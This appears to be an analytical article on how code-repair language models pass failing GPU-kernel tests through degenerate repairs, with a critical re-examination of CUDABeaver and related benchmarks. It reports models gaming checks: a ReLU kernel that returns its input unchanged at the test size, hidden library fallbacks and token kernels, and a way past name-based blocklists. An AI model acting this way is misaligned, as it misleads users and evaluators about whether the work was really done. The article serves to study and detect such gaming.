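# How code-repair models pass failing tests by simplifying the code, and the prompts meant to stop them

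## What it means to repair code by simplifying it

Automated program repair uses software to correct faulty code. Large language models now do much of this work. A model reads failing code and its error messages, then writes a changed version. A test suite runs the changed code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. If some tests still fail, the results go back to the model for another attempt. This cycle is called a repair loop, and researchers commonly score it by pass@k, the share of tasks solved within k attempts.

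A model can also get tests to pass by making the program do less. It can remove the fast algorithm that contained the bug, hand the job to an existing library, or delete the feature that fails. A degenerate repair is a change that passes the tests by giving up something the code had to keep, such as its speed or its custom implementation. Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026) call the GPU case "repair by degeneration" in *CUDA Beaver*. Most measurements of the problem come from GPU code, because the loss there can be measured as longer running time.

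### What a test suite can observe

*CuTeGen* (Saba, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical loop for writing fast GPU programs. The system compiles each candidate, runs it on random inputs and compares the outputs with a trusted reference program's. It adds any compiler messages, crashes or mismatched outputs to the next prompt. The model first explains the likely cause, then proposes edits to particular lines. The loop ends when the outputs match or the budget runs out. The system times the programs only afterwards, in a separate optimisation stage.

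Comparing outputs works well for catching unintentional mistakes. No general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every input, so Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used five random inputs per task in *KernelBench*, a widely used benchmark of GPU programming tasks. They checked that choice on 100 generated programs. The 50 that passed on all five inputs also passed on all of a larger set of 100 inputs, and the 19 that produced wrong values failed on every input in both sets.

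Code fitted to the test inputs can pass without doing the task. One KernelBench task is to write a fast ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The test inputs all lay between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) documents that GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the size used in the test. The benchmark credited the program with a 374-fold speedup, though a single negative number in the test data would have shown that it was wrong.

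Tests can also be too weak to detect that a function has stopped working. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test-writing tasks, the evaluators replaced the entire body of a mail-handling function with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 had written tests asserting that the result was 0, that no calls took place and that two messages remained in the mailbox, all of which are also true when the function does nothing but return 0.

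Comparing outputs can't verify some properties of a program, however good the inputs and assertions are. Without a separate check, a correctness test doesn't measure how long the program took or show whether the project's own code or a library produced the answer. A feature that no test calls can disappear without any test failing.

### GPU kernels for the newcomer

A kernel is a small program, usually written by hand for speed, that runs in parallel on a GPU or similar chip. Kernels do the heavy arithmetic in training and running AI models. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) roughly estimates that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide.

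A kernel starts many threads, each running the same code on different data. NVIDIA's *Writing SIMT Kernels* explains that threads are grouped into blocks, and that a thread calculates the index of its data element by multiplying its block's number by the block size and adding its own position within the block. With 128 threads per block, thread 5 of block 2 handles element 261. A mistake in this arithmetic is an indexing bug, which makes the thread read or write the wrong element, often without a crash.

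A GPU kernel's speed depends largely on how it uses memory. All threads can reach the GPU's global memory, which is large but slow, and the threads of one block also share a small, much faster memory. In the simplest kernel for multiplying two N×N matrices, A and B, each thread computes one entry of the result by reading a full row of A and a full column of B from global memory. This takes about 2N³ reads in all, most of which repeat what neighbouring threads have already fetched. Tiling reduces this repetition. The threads of a block together copy a small square of each matrix into shared memory, wait for one another to finish copying, do all the arithmetic those squares allow, and move on to the next pair. With squares T elements wide, global reads fall to about 2N³/T. Tiling also adds index arithmetic and more points where threads have to wait for each other, and both can introduce bugs.

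Optimization can make a CUDA kernel much faster. *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance*, a programmer's worklog, starts with a naive kernel that runs at 1.3% of the speed of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own matrix library. Better-ordered memory access raises that to 8.5%, caching in shared memory to 12.8%, and two-dimensional tiling to 68.7%.

Fusion, the other relevant optimisation, merges several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results never travel to global memory and back. In one example from *KernelBench*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's announcement of the benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fused a matrix multiplication, a division, a sum and a scaling into a single kernel that ran about three times as fast as the four separate steps.

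Those separate steps were PyTorch operators. PyTorch is a standard machine-learning library whose ready-made operators call expertly tuned kernels underneath. KernelBench and its descendants use a PyTorch program as the reference, which means it supplies both the right answer and the time to beat. Speedup is the reference implementation's running time divided by the candidate's, so a value below 1 means that the candidate is slower. A performance gate counts a repair as successful only if it is correct and its speedup reaches a set threshold p. Ouyang and colleagues report a closely related score over N tasks:

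fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and speedup > p) / N

At p = 0 this is simply the share of correct kernels, whatever their speed.

### Three forms of degenerate repair

The plainest way to repair code by simplifying it is to remove an optimisation. The model replaces a tiled kernel with an untiled one, or makes threads wait where they used to copy and compute at the same time. This removes the bug along with the code that contained it. Saba and colleagues write that naive debugging often does this, and that it typically destroys the structure that further tuning would have built on.

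A library fallback is a call to an existing routine, such as a PyTorch operator, that does the work the custom code was supposed to do. *Kevin* (2025), which describes training a model to write kernels, reports that the model, when asked for a custom ReLU kernel, called PyTorch's ReLU and was rewarded for a correct answer at a speedup of 1.0. Less visibly, the model also wrapped a faulty kernel in an error handler that switched to PyTorch when the kernel failed. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists programs that contain a genuine kernel but never call it, a pattern that *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) labels the "forgotten kernel". A reviewer who checks only that the file contains a kernel will miss both the error handler and the forgotten kernel. These cases come from writing kernels from scratch, but a model repairing a broken kernel could do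 the same.

The third form drops part of the program's structure or function. Feature deletion removes the code that contains a defect, so the function disappears along with the defect. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted defects in proposed changes to open-source projects and found that coding agents often removed a defect by deleting the newly added file. Wynter therefore keeps one score for runs that remove the defect by any means and another for runs that remove it while leaving the added files in place with code in them. The agents were told to review the change and could not run tests, so failing tests cannot have prompted the deletions. The definition of feature deletion still applies directly to repairs driven by tests.

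Two better-known tricks differ from all of these. A model can edit or delete the failing test, or it can hard-code the expected outputs instead of computing them. Restoring the original test exposes the first trick, and running the program on fresh inputs exposes the second. GPT-5.5's ReLU belongs with hard-coding because fresh inputs expose it. An untiled kernel or a library call gives the right answer on fresh inputs too, so more output comparisons of the same kind will not reveal it. If a model deletes a feature, a test that calls the feature will fail, but such a test may not exist.

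Reward hacking is a broader term for scoring well on the measure used in training or evaluation without doing the intended task. It covers doctored tests, recited answers and, when a score is at stake, degenerate repairs. The term also often suggests a motive. *KernelBench-Verified* calls the ReLU case deliberate because the program had a proper kernel for inputs of other sizes. That is a reasonable reading, but "degenerate repair" describes the change to the code without assuming a motive.

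### One bug, three repairs

The figures in this example are invented. A tiled matrix-multiplication kernel gives wrong results because it loads its tile of matrix B with rows and columns swapped. Saba and colleagues call this the most common structural bug in convolution kernels rewritten as matrix multiplications. The PyTorch reference takes 1.0 ms. Three models each return a repair that passes every test.

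| Repair | Change | Time | Speedup | Gate at p = 0.7 | Custom kernel does the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Corrects the index | 0.8 ms | 1.25 | Passes | Yes |
| B | Removes the tiling | 6 ms | 0.17 | Fails | Yes |
| C | Calls the library | 1.0 ms | 1.0 | Passes | No |

The three are equally correct. The untiled kernel takes 7.5 times as long as the properly repaired one, close to the eightfold gap in the worklog between a kernel with two-dimensional tiling and an untiled kernel with well-ordered memory access. A gate at 0.7 easily rejects the untiled kernel but accepts the library call, because a program that calls the reference runs at the reference's speed.

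Raising the threshold to 1.0 would be a poor remedy. Repeated timings vary by a few per cent, so the library call would pass or fail largely by chance. Genuine kernels that run slower than PyTorch would also fail, and these are common. Even Saba and colleagues' system, which had a stage devoted to speed, beat PyTorch on only 76 of 209 tasks.

The gate can also miss a loss of speed because it compares the repaired kernel with the reference, not with the kernel's own speed before it broke. Suppose a bug appears in a fused kernel like the one that ran three times as fast as PyTorch, and a model repairs it by splitting it back into separate steps that run at PyTorch's speed. The kernel has lost two thirds of its speed, but its speedup over the reference is still 1.0.

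Catching the library call requires an integrity check, which tests how the program computes its result rather than whether the output is right. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) uses a simple one in its training environment, which marks a candidate as incorrect if no kernel written in Triton, a language for GPU programming, runs. This would stop Repair C as it stands, but might not if Repair C added a token kernel, such as the "identity kernel" in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, which computes nothing and only copies a finished result from one place to another. The untiled kernel would also pass this kind of check, because it is custom code that does its own computation, so the gate is still necessary.

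The example applies less neatly outside GPU code. Removing a web service's cache to pass a test causes the same kind of loss as Repair B, but few projects keep a timed reference for each function, so the speedup column would usually be blank.

### When simplifying is the right repair

Repair C is degenerate only if the task called for a custom kernel. The basic KernelBench prompt lets the model choose which PyTorch operators to replace, so it may still use a library call for an operator it leaves unchanged. By contrast, the debugging guide that Saba and colleagues give their model contains a prohibition, meaning an instruction in the prompt or project files that forbids a named shortcut. Under that guide, the model may not fall back to cuBLAS unless the original code was already meant to call it.

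Sometimes the user wants the simpler program. Fixes by human developers often include deletions, and models seem, if anything, to delete less than developers do. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, compared model patches with developers' own on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests. On tasks that all five models solved, even the best model made on average only 71.7% of the deletions the developer had made. The researchers then added checks that the old code was gone to 34 tasks whose fixes involved a lot of deletion. With these checks, the success rate of four newer models fell from 63.2% to 41.9%. The researchers caution that a patch which keeps the old code may still be a valid repair. Even so, the result counts against treating deletion as suspicious in itself, because ordinary tests can miss a failure to delete code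 as easily as they can miss a wrong deletion.

An optimisation can also be incorrect. GPT-5.5's ReLU got its 374-fold speedup from a bypass that skipped the work, so the correct repair would remove the bypass and lose the speedup. Simplifying code can even make it faster. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which only requires scaling each row by one number. Several models wrote code that did this instead of the full multiplication, and it ran more than 12 times as fast as PyTorch.

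The last case is a simplification declared as a first step. JAX's *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell*, a tutorial for recent NVIDIA chips, starts with a simple, slow kernel and improves it in stages. Saba and colleagues allow less. During debugging, the model may temporarily make copying and computing take turns, provided it restores the original arrangement once it has found the fault. It may not swap in a simpler kernel, even for diagnosis. That seems strict for everyday programming, where a simple version that works is often the best tool for finding out why the fast one doesn't. But in an automated loop that stops as soon as the tests pass, a temporary simplification can easily become the final answer.

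Whether a simplification counts as degenerate repair depends on whether it drops something the task required and whether the model says so. Suppose a user asks for correct results now and speed later. A model that returns the untiled kernel and notes that it runs at a sixth of PyTorch's speed has done the job. If the user needed the speed, the same response is an unfinished repair, but the user knows what is missing and can ask for another attempt. If the model describes the change only as "fixed indexing bug", the user is left to discover the slowdown in production.

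It is often harder to judge what the task required, because people leave much of it unwritten. Wynter points out that many of a project's rules appear only in contributor guides or aren't written down at all. Someone who hands over a tiled kernel with a failing test will rarely add "and keep the tiling", because speed is the only reason to write a tiled kernel by hand.

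## Controlled tests that start from broken GPU code

Most benchmarks for GPU code test how well models write new kernels. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 176 such tasks. CUDABeaver (Li and colleagues, May 2026) tests repair, using 213 broken programs written in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. Li and colleagues gave the programs to seven language models and counted how many repairs were correct and how many were also fast enough.

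Scores fell sharply when repairs also had to be fast. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the seven models, repaired 55.5% of the programs when a correct answer was enough, but only 30.0% when the repair also had to run at 70% of the reference program's speed or better. Li and colleagues warn that it would be premature to attribute the whole difference to degenerate repair, and their tables support the warning. There is fairly good evidence that GPT-5.4 often returned correct but very slow programs, but much weaker evidence that it or any of the other models took a fast design and simplified it.

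### What a task contains

Li and colleagues collected most of the broken programs from runs in which language models tried to write CUDA code and failed. Versions of Kimi wrote 85 of the programs, GPT-5.4 wrote 46, Gemma-4-31B wrote 32, and two Qwen models wrote 33 between them. The model's code had passed its checks in the remaining 17 cases, so Li and colleagues edited it by hand until it failed in a chosen way.

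Of the tasks, 84 come from KernelBench and 49 from a set of CUDA samples. Another 30 involve NVIDIA's libraries for linear algebra and Fourier transforms. The rest include very demanding code, such as 20 tasks from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's toolkit for matrix kernels, and 10 from FlashAttention-2, a fast method for the attention step in language models.

About half of the programs, 105, do not build or do not fit the test harness, the software that runs the tests. Another 45 give wrong results, 18 crash on a memory error and 4 run out of time. The last 41 are labeled "perf_broken", apparently because they were too slow. This mix limits what the benchmark can show about lost speed, because a program that has never compiled has no running time to compare with that of its repaired version.

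The model receives a description of the task, the broken program, the commands that build and test it, and the error output. It may edit one file. After each attempt, the harness builds and runs the program, then uses a fixed set of text patterns to sort the log into one of eight categories, such as a build error, an illegal memory access or a wrong result. It chooses a short message based on the category, fills in details from the log, and sends it to the model. By default, the model also sees up to four earlier rounds of its attempts.

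A model gets up to five attempts, but the loop often ends early because the program passes or the harness classifies the model as stuck. Across all seven models, the harness processed 3,970 attempts, or about 2.7 per task. When a model repairs its own broken code, Li and colleagues count only its first four repairs, because it has in effect already used one attempt.

### How the scoring works

By default Li and colleagues set the performance gate at p = 0.7. They also split the final score into the part a model earns on its first attempt and the part it earns later:

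pass@k = pass@1 + (1 − pass@1) × debug_rate@k

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that pass on the first attempt, and debug_rate@k is the share of the remaining tasks that pass on a later one. For GPT-5.4 at the default gate, pass@1 is 14.5% and debug_rate@5 is 17.1%, so the score is 14.5% + 85.5% × 17.1%, or 29.1%. About half of GPT-5.4's passes came from later attempts, while the other models with a published split got most of their passes on the first attempt.

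Li and colleagues conclude that only GPT-5.4 recovers measurably from a failed first attempt, because it is the only model whose debug_rate exceeds its pass@1. That seems too strong, since Qwen3.6-27B later solved 9.9% of the tasks it had first failed, and its pass@1 was only 10.3%. Comparing the two rates reflects the balance between a model's first and later attempts more than whether the later ones helped.

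The speed requirement seems to have played no part in the repair loop. Li and colleagues re-timed the programs afterwards, and their count of failed tasks also suggests this. They list 89 tasks that GPT-5.4 "never passed" under the default settings. In the threshold sweep, GPT-5.4 produced a correct program, regardless of speed, on 111 of the 200 tasks, which leaves 89. If the loop had applied the 0.7 speed threshold, 140 tasks would have failed.

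So when a model returned a correct but extremely slow program, the loop ended in apparent success, and the model got no message about the speed and no further attempt. The benchmark therefore measures how fast a model's repairs are when the loop rewards only correctness, not whether the model could have made them faster if asked.

### Raising the speed requirement

Li and colleagues rescored the same repairs at different values of p to see how much the gate matters. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved within five attempts.

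| Model | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 1.0 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% | 37.5% | 32.0% | 30.0% | 24.5% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 33.0% | 31.0% | 26.0% | 22.0% | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 26.5% | 26.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.5% | 23.5% | 22.5% | 20.5% | 16.5% | 9.5% |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 22.0% | 21.0% | 20.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
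| GLM-4.7 | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 13.5% | 12.0% | 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 13.5% | 13.0% | 11.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.4's rate of correct repairs fell by 40 percentage points between p = 0 and p = 1.5, while MiniMax-M2.7's fell by 8.5. Much of that difference is because MiniMax-M2.7 had only 27 correct repairs at p = 0. In proportion, GPT-5.4 lost 72% of its correct repairs and MiniMax-M2.7 lost 63%.

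The 40-point figure is also a poor measure of degenerate repair. It spans the whole range from no speed requirement to a gate of 1.5, which requires a repair to run one and a half times as fast as the reference, though the paper's abstract links it to a "minor" tightening. Many faithful repairs would fail at that gate, because genuine kernels often run slower than the reference.

The first step of the sweep, a gate of 0.1, rejects only programs that take more than ten times as long as the reference. GPT-5.4 still lost 36 repairs at this step, while the other six models together lost 10. At the default gate of p = 0.7, GPT-5.4 had lost 51, so most of its loss came from these very slow programs.

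Replacing a tuned kernel with a plain one could easily produce slowdowns of this size. For example, all the untiled kernels in the matrix-multiplication worklog described earlier would fail a gate of 0.1 if NVIDIA's library were the reference.

One likely reason this happened so much more to GPT-5.4 is that it solved tasks on which the other models produced nothing correct. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks by how many of six models, excluding MiniMax-M2.7, could solve them. On 57 tasks, only one or two models succeeded. GPT-5.4 solved 54 of these, including at least 31 that none of the other five solved. Many of its slow programs may come from this group. The speed requirement turns a slow success into a failure, but it doesn't change the result for a model that had already failed the task.

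GPT-5.4 lost the most from the gate, but it still had the highest score at every threshold. It would have been the best choice for a user who needed any correct program, and also for one who needed a program 1.5 times as fast as the reference.

### Programs that were slow from the start

The 41 "perf_broken" programs complicate the sweep. Li and colleagues use the label only for starting programs, never for a model's attempts. They describe it as one of five kinds of failure and mention performance checks as part of the curation. The label probably means that these programs already gave correct answers but ran too slowly.

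If so, a model could return a program unchanged and pass at p = 0, then fail at p = 0.7 without having simplified anything. That would be a failure to repair rather than a degenerate repair, because the program would be just as slow as before.

The published figures limit how many of the rejected repairs could have come from these programs, but they don't give the exact number. Li and colleagues report each model's success rate at p = 0 for each kind of starting failure, which can be converted into the number of correct repairs that began from a slow program. If a model lost more repairs than this at p = 0.7, the excess must have come from programs with other kinds of starting failure.

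| Model | Correct repairs at p = 0 | From slow starts | Lost at p = 0.7 | Minimum lost from other starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 29 | 51 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 66 | 18 | 22 | 4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 | 16 | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49 | 13 | 8 | 0 |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 44 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 31 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 27 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

For five of the seven models, lost repairs that started from slow code could account for the entire drop at the default gate. The other two, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus, must have lost some repairs that started from other kinds of failure. GPT-5.4 lost at least 22 of these.

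These figures are lower bounds, and the true ones are probably higher. Qwen3.6-Plus repaired 18 slow starts but lost only 4 repairs of any kind at p = 0.1, so most of its results on slow starts must have run at more than a tenth of the reference's speed. If GPT-5.4's results on those programs were similar, most of the 36 repairs it lost at p = 0.1 were of other programs.

It is also unclear whether the slow starts really were correct. A model that returned a correct program unchanged should always pass at p = 0, yet GPT-5.4 failed on 12 of the 41 and MiniMax-M2.7 failed on 36. Perhaps the models rewrote working code and broke it because the task presents the code as broken. All 41 programs come from multi-file projects in demanding areas, and they include every FlashAttention and layer-normalisation task in the benchmark. But some of the programs may also have failed a correctness test. In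 that case, passing at p = 0 did require a real change to the code, and slow starts explain less of the drop.

### Do later attempts make the code slower?

A model can score lower at a stricter gate because its code was slow from the first attempt or because the reference is very fast. To separate these causes from degradation during the loop, Li and colleagues compared the speed of each model's later passes with that of its first-attempt passes. They report "degeneration rates" between 9.1% and 56.2%, depending on the model.

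This comparison is most likely between a model's later passes on some tasks and its first-attempt passes on others. Li and colleagues ran one attempt on every task and then gave further attempts only to the tasks that had failed, so no task has both a first-attempt pass and a later one. The comparison would be strong evidence if it compared two passes on the same task.

Comparing a model with itself removes differences between models, but those two groups of tasks still differ in difficulty. Twelve tasks were easy enough that all six models solved them on the first attempt. Tasks that need three or four attempts are harder, and their references may well be harder to match, so later passes could be slower on average even if no model ever removed an optimisation.

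The samples behind the rates are also small. GLM-4.7 produced only 31 correct repairs, about half of them on the first attempt, so a single task would move its degeneration rate by roughly seven points.

Li and colleagues also report that about one third of later passes ran slower than the reference, a figure that is hard to interpret on its own. In the sweep across the seven models, 171 of 381 correct repairs (45%) failed a gate of 1.0. If only a third of later passes failed it, first-attempt passes must have failed it more often than later ones. We would expect the opposite if each round of the loop made the code slower. The two figures may cover different sets of repairs, so this doesn't prove that later attempts were faster, but it does weaken the case that the slowness built up over the loop.

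Li and colleagues also gave each model five independent attempts at the broken program, instead of five attempts linked by feedback. If the feedback loop were causing most of the damage, the independent attempts should do better under a speed requirement. GPT-5.4 improved from 29.1% to 34.7%, but Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 23.0% to 13.1% and Qwen3.6-27B from 19.2% to 13.6%. The independent attempts also used a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, so feedback was not the only difference.

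This evidence does not rule out degenerate repair, because a model can discard the tiling on its first attempt to fix a broken program. But the evidence does not establish that models start by preserving a design and then abandon it as failures accumulate.

### Missing timings and changing denominators

The speed measurements were consistent for most programs. Li and colleagues launched each program ten times, with 100 timed runs per launch on KernelBench tasks. The median variation between launches was 0.8%, but it exceeded 3% for about a quarter of the measured results and 9.3% for a tenth. They kept these noisier results to avoid selecting only convenient ones. This is reasonable, but it means some repairs close to a threshold passed or failed by luck.

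Li and colleagues had no repeated measurements for 48 of the 232 passing results (21%), because the program either would not run on the available GPUs or failed to build in the mode used for timing. For these, they used the single timing that the test harness had recorded. These repairs still count towards the gated scores, with no estimate of how much their timings vary.

The timing appendix mentions 196 measured results as well as the 48 single timings, which makes 244 rather than 232, while the sweep contains 381 correct repairs. The scoring is unlikely to have failed every repair without a listed timing, because 335 repairs passed the gate of 0.1. The appendix probably describes an earlier or smaller set of runs. Still, GPT-5.4's sudden loss of 36 repairs at p = 0.1 is the most important number in the sweep, and missing or faulty timings recorded as very low speeds would produce the same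 drop. A list of those 36 programs with their running times would show whether this happened.

The number of tasks also changes from table to table. The full benchmark has 213 tasks, the sweep uses 200, and the difficulty ranking uses 208. This is why GPT-5.4 scores 30.0% (60 of 200) at the default gate in the sweep but 29.1% (62 of 213) on the full benchmark. The differences are small and don't affect the main pattern.

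Gemma-4-31B is a more serious case because its results by type of failure cover only 168 of the 200 tasks. Of those 168, 53 were repaired correctly. The sweep's 26.5% equals 53 divided by 200, so it appears to include the 32 tasks without results as failures. On the tasks with results, Gemma-4-31B solved 31.5%, close to Qwen3.6-Plus's 33.0%.

The table that breaks scores down by difficulty also seems to be mislabeled. It is labeled as using the 0.7 gate, but the results in it add up to 111 repairs for GPT-5.4 and 66 for Qwen3.6-Plus, which are their totals with no speed requirement. GPT-5.4's score of about 94% on the moderately difficult tasks therefore covers correct programs of any speed.

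### Being stuck is a different problem

CUDABeaver records four signs that a model has stopped making progress. The model may submit the same code twice in a row, return to an earlier version, alternate between error types, or get the same error type and first error message three times in a row. The harness ends the loop as soon as it detects any of these signs.

At least one sign appeared in 85.4% of GPT-5.4's failed tasks and in more than 98% of the failed tasks of the five other models with published figures. The models got stuck in different ways. In its failed tasks, GPT-5.4 mostly kept running into the same error, but it never submitted the same code twice in a row. GLM-4.7 resubmitted identical code in about half of its failed tasks.

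Li and colleagues calculated these signs only for tasks on which the model never produced a correct program. The signs therefore do not measure degenerate repair, which passes the tests. A model that keeps resubmitting a broken tiled kernel has failed, but it hasn't removed the tiling.

The repeated-error sign is also rather crude. Li and colleagues interpret it as a model being stuck on the same concrete bug, but the harness compares only the type of error and the first matching piece of text in the log. A model that fixed one indexing bug and then exposed another could get the same "wrong result" message each time and appear stuck despite making progress.

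Stopping early may hide some degenerate repairs. A model that fails three times in the same way might abandon the difficult design on its fourth attempt and write something simpler, but in CUDABeaver it often wouldn't get a fourth attempt. Longer loops, like those a programmer might leave running overnight, could therefore produce more degenerate repairs, and also more genuine ones, than appeared in this benchmark.

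### What the models were told

The feedback messages are short and include no instruction to preserve the program's speed or design. After a failed build, the model receives the first lines of the compiler's output and a request to revise the code so that it compiles. After a wrong result, it receives the shape of the input, the permitted error, the largest and average errors, a sample of the mismatched values, and a request to revise.

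Two messages do concern performance. If the program runs out of memory, the model is advised to "reduce memory footprint or tile more aggressively", which would favour keeping an optimisation. If the program exceeds the time limit, the model is advised to look for endless loops or for launches that use too little of the GPU. But the time limit exists to stop programs that hang, so a program that takes ten times as long as the reference triggers no message if it still finishes within the limit.

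Li and colleagues say the initial task prompts specify the task and what the test expects, without giving away the reference solution. Some prompts may also mention speed, but every message after a failed attempt is about an error, and none reminds the model that the design should also be fast. This part of the experiment probably carries over best to ordinary software, where repair loops also mostly send back compiler errors and failed tests and rarely mention properties the tests don't check.

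Scores on CUDABeaver depend on how the loop presents errors as well as on the model. GPT-5.4 solved 29.1% of tasks with the default formatted messages and 43.7% with the raw error log, but Qwen3.6-27B did better with the formatted messages, at 19.2% against 15.0%. Longer histories did not reliably help. Five of the six models did better when they saw fewer than four earlier rounds. Among the history lengths, GPT-5.4 did best with one round, at 33.3%.

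The benchmark has a separate defence against library fallbacks. Each task file can list forbidden names, and the harness searches the submitted code for them before testing it. One published example forbids `cublasSgemm` and `cusolverDnSgetrf`, NVIDIA's routines for multiplying and factorising matrices.

Searching for names blocks the most obvious library calls, but it is easy to get around. NVIDIA's matrix library also contains `cublasGemmEx`, which multiplies matrices and does not match either forbidden name. Only the speed requirement can catch a removed optimisation.

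### Correct answers that may not be correct

Everything above assumes that a repair that passes at p = 0 works, which is not certain for the 84 KernelBench tasks. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) examines the kind of test that KernelBench and similar benchmarks use, which compares outputs on a few inputs of one fixed shape and number format. The experiment used 15 correct small programs and 9 with the sort of bugs that language models introduce. The fixed-shape test accepts such bugs.

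Sarkar then tested the same programs on randomly generated inputs suited to each operation and compared the results with a high-precision calculation. This caught all 9 faulty programs and accepted all 15 correct ones. A slightly larger set gave the same pass/fail results on five types of GPU. This is consistent with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that five random inputs worked as well as 100, because their larger test added more random values. Many of the bugs that such a test misses appear only when the input's shape changes.

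Sarkar planted the bugs, so the experiment cannot show how often real models introduce such bugs. But it does mean that some of the repairs CUDABeaver counts as correct may be wrong, including some that pass the speed requirement, because a kernel that handles only the tested shape can be very fast.

### What a stronger test would compare

CUDABeaver compares each repair with a reference program, so it can miss a loss of speed, as in the earlier example of the fused kernel. It can also reject a repair that keeps every optimisation in the original if the original was slower than the reference.

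The 17 programs that Li and colleagues broke by hand avoid this problem because each had passed its checks before the edit, so the original's running time can serve as the standard. If the repaired program is slower than the original, reading its code would show whether the model removed the tiling or made some other mistake. Seventeen programs are too few to rank models, but researchers could create many more by taking fast, working kernels, planting one bug in each, and keeping the originals for comparison.

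The later paper *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (August 2026) also starts from broken kernels, in this case for Huawei's Ascend chips. It counts a repair as successful if the program compiles, matches its specification and gives correct results on an extended set of tests. It has no speed requirement, so an untiled kernel could count as a full success unless the specification called for tiling.

CUDABeaver's published scores cover only the original seven models, and developers have released stronger ones since May 2026. A newer model might properly repair more of the difficult kernels, or it might find slow but correct answers to problems that earlier models could not solve, as GPT-5.4 seems to have done. Either would raise scores at p = 0, so a rerun would also need to report running times.

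## Logs of repair loops and training runs

CUDABeaver's published results don't follow a program from one attempt to the next, so they can't show a kernel losing speed during repair. Records from other repair loops do describe successive versions of the same code. They contain many slow repairs, but hardly any in which a model visibly gave up a fast design. The clearest cases of models falling back on library code come from training runs that rewarded them for kernels that passed. Some of those cases were first attempts rather than repairs.

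### More correct kernels, lower average speed

GEAK is an agent that writes Triton kernels in rounds, with separate modules for generating, evaluating, reflecting on and optimising code. Wang and colleagues ran it on the 176 tasks of KernelBenchX, using DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat as the underlying model. It ran for three rounds, wrote four candidates per round, and kept the five best programs as context.

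| | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that compile | 52.3% | 68.8% |
| Correct programs | 18.2% | 30.7% |
| Mean speedup of correct programs | 1.58 | 1.44 |

The number of correct kernels rose from 32 to 54. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in speed to rescued kernels, which failed in one round and passed in the next. Kernels rescued in the second round had an average speedup of 1.16, against 1.58 for those that were already correct. In the third round the averages were 1.32 and 1.46.

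These averages could have fallen without any kernel slowing down, if the kernels GEAK took longer to get right were slower than the ones it got right immediately. Suppose the original 32 kernels stay at 1.58, and the kernels repaired later add 13 at 1.16 and then 9 at 1.32. The overall mean falls to 1.46 and then to 1.44, matching the published figures. The split into 13 and 9 is a guess, but it shows that the falling average is not evidence that the loop made working kernels slower.

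The speedup figures also differ without explanation. Wang and colleagues give GEAK a mean speedup of 1.15 in their overall comparison of methods, with the same 30.7% of programs correct. This speedup may differ from the earlier one because it was measured on different GPUs, since the researchers used six, or because it was averaged differently. Wang and colleagues also predict that further rounds would not reverse the decline, but three rounds are too few to establish that.

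### What GEAK changed between rounds

Wang and colleagues classified 352 edits between adjacent rounds, the number expected from 176 tasks with two transitions each. They list counts for four types, which leaves 48 edits unaccounted for.

| Type of edit | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No substantial change | 102 | 29% |
| Mask fix | 101 | 29% |
| Delegated operation added or removed | 65 | 18% |
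| Number-format or casting fix | 36 | 10% |
| Not listed | 48 | 14% |

A mask marks the positions in a block of data that a kernel should ignore, such as those past the end of the data. One GEAK kernel was meant to average the exponentials of its inputs, but it filled the empty positions with zeros before taking exponentials. Because exp(0) is 1, each empty position added 1 to the total. Correcting a mask fixes this kind of bug and barely slows the kernel, so most of the 101 mask fixes were probably faithful repairs.

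Delegated operations, in which the code hands work to an existing routine, are the only listed type that clearly covers library fallback. Their count combines edits that added such a call with edits that removed one, so the number of new fallbacks could be anywhere from zero to 65. None of the listed types covers removing an optimisation, although some of the other 48 edits may have removed one. Wang and colleagues describe edits meant to improve speed as rare.

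Their most detailed example is a kernel called `expand_where`, which has to reproduce PyTorch's `where` operation. That operation takes a condition and two arrays, and uses the condition to pick each output value from one of the arrays. If the three inputs have different shapes, PyTorch stretches the smaller ones to fit.

GEAK's first version did not compile. The second compiled, but it matched some output positions to the wrong input elements when the shapes differed. The third gave correct results but took about 13 times as long as PyTorch (a speedup of 0.076). It only has to choose and copy one value for each output element, but to do so it loops over the dimensions, works out the element's coordinate in each, and looks up the shape and memory spacing of each input separately.

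This repair is slow, but it doesn't fit the definition of a degenerate one because `expand_where` never had a fast version. The kernel first passed in the last round, so GEAK had no round left to improve it. A performance gate of 0.1 would have rejected this kernel.

### Are the rescued tasks harder?

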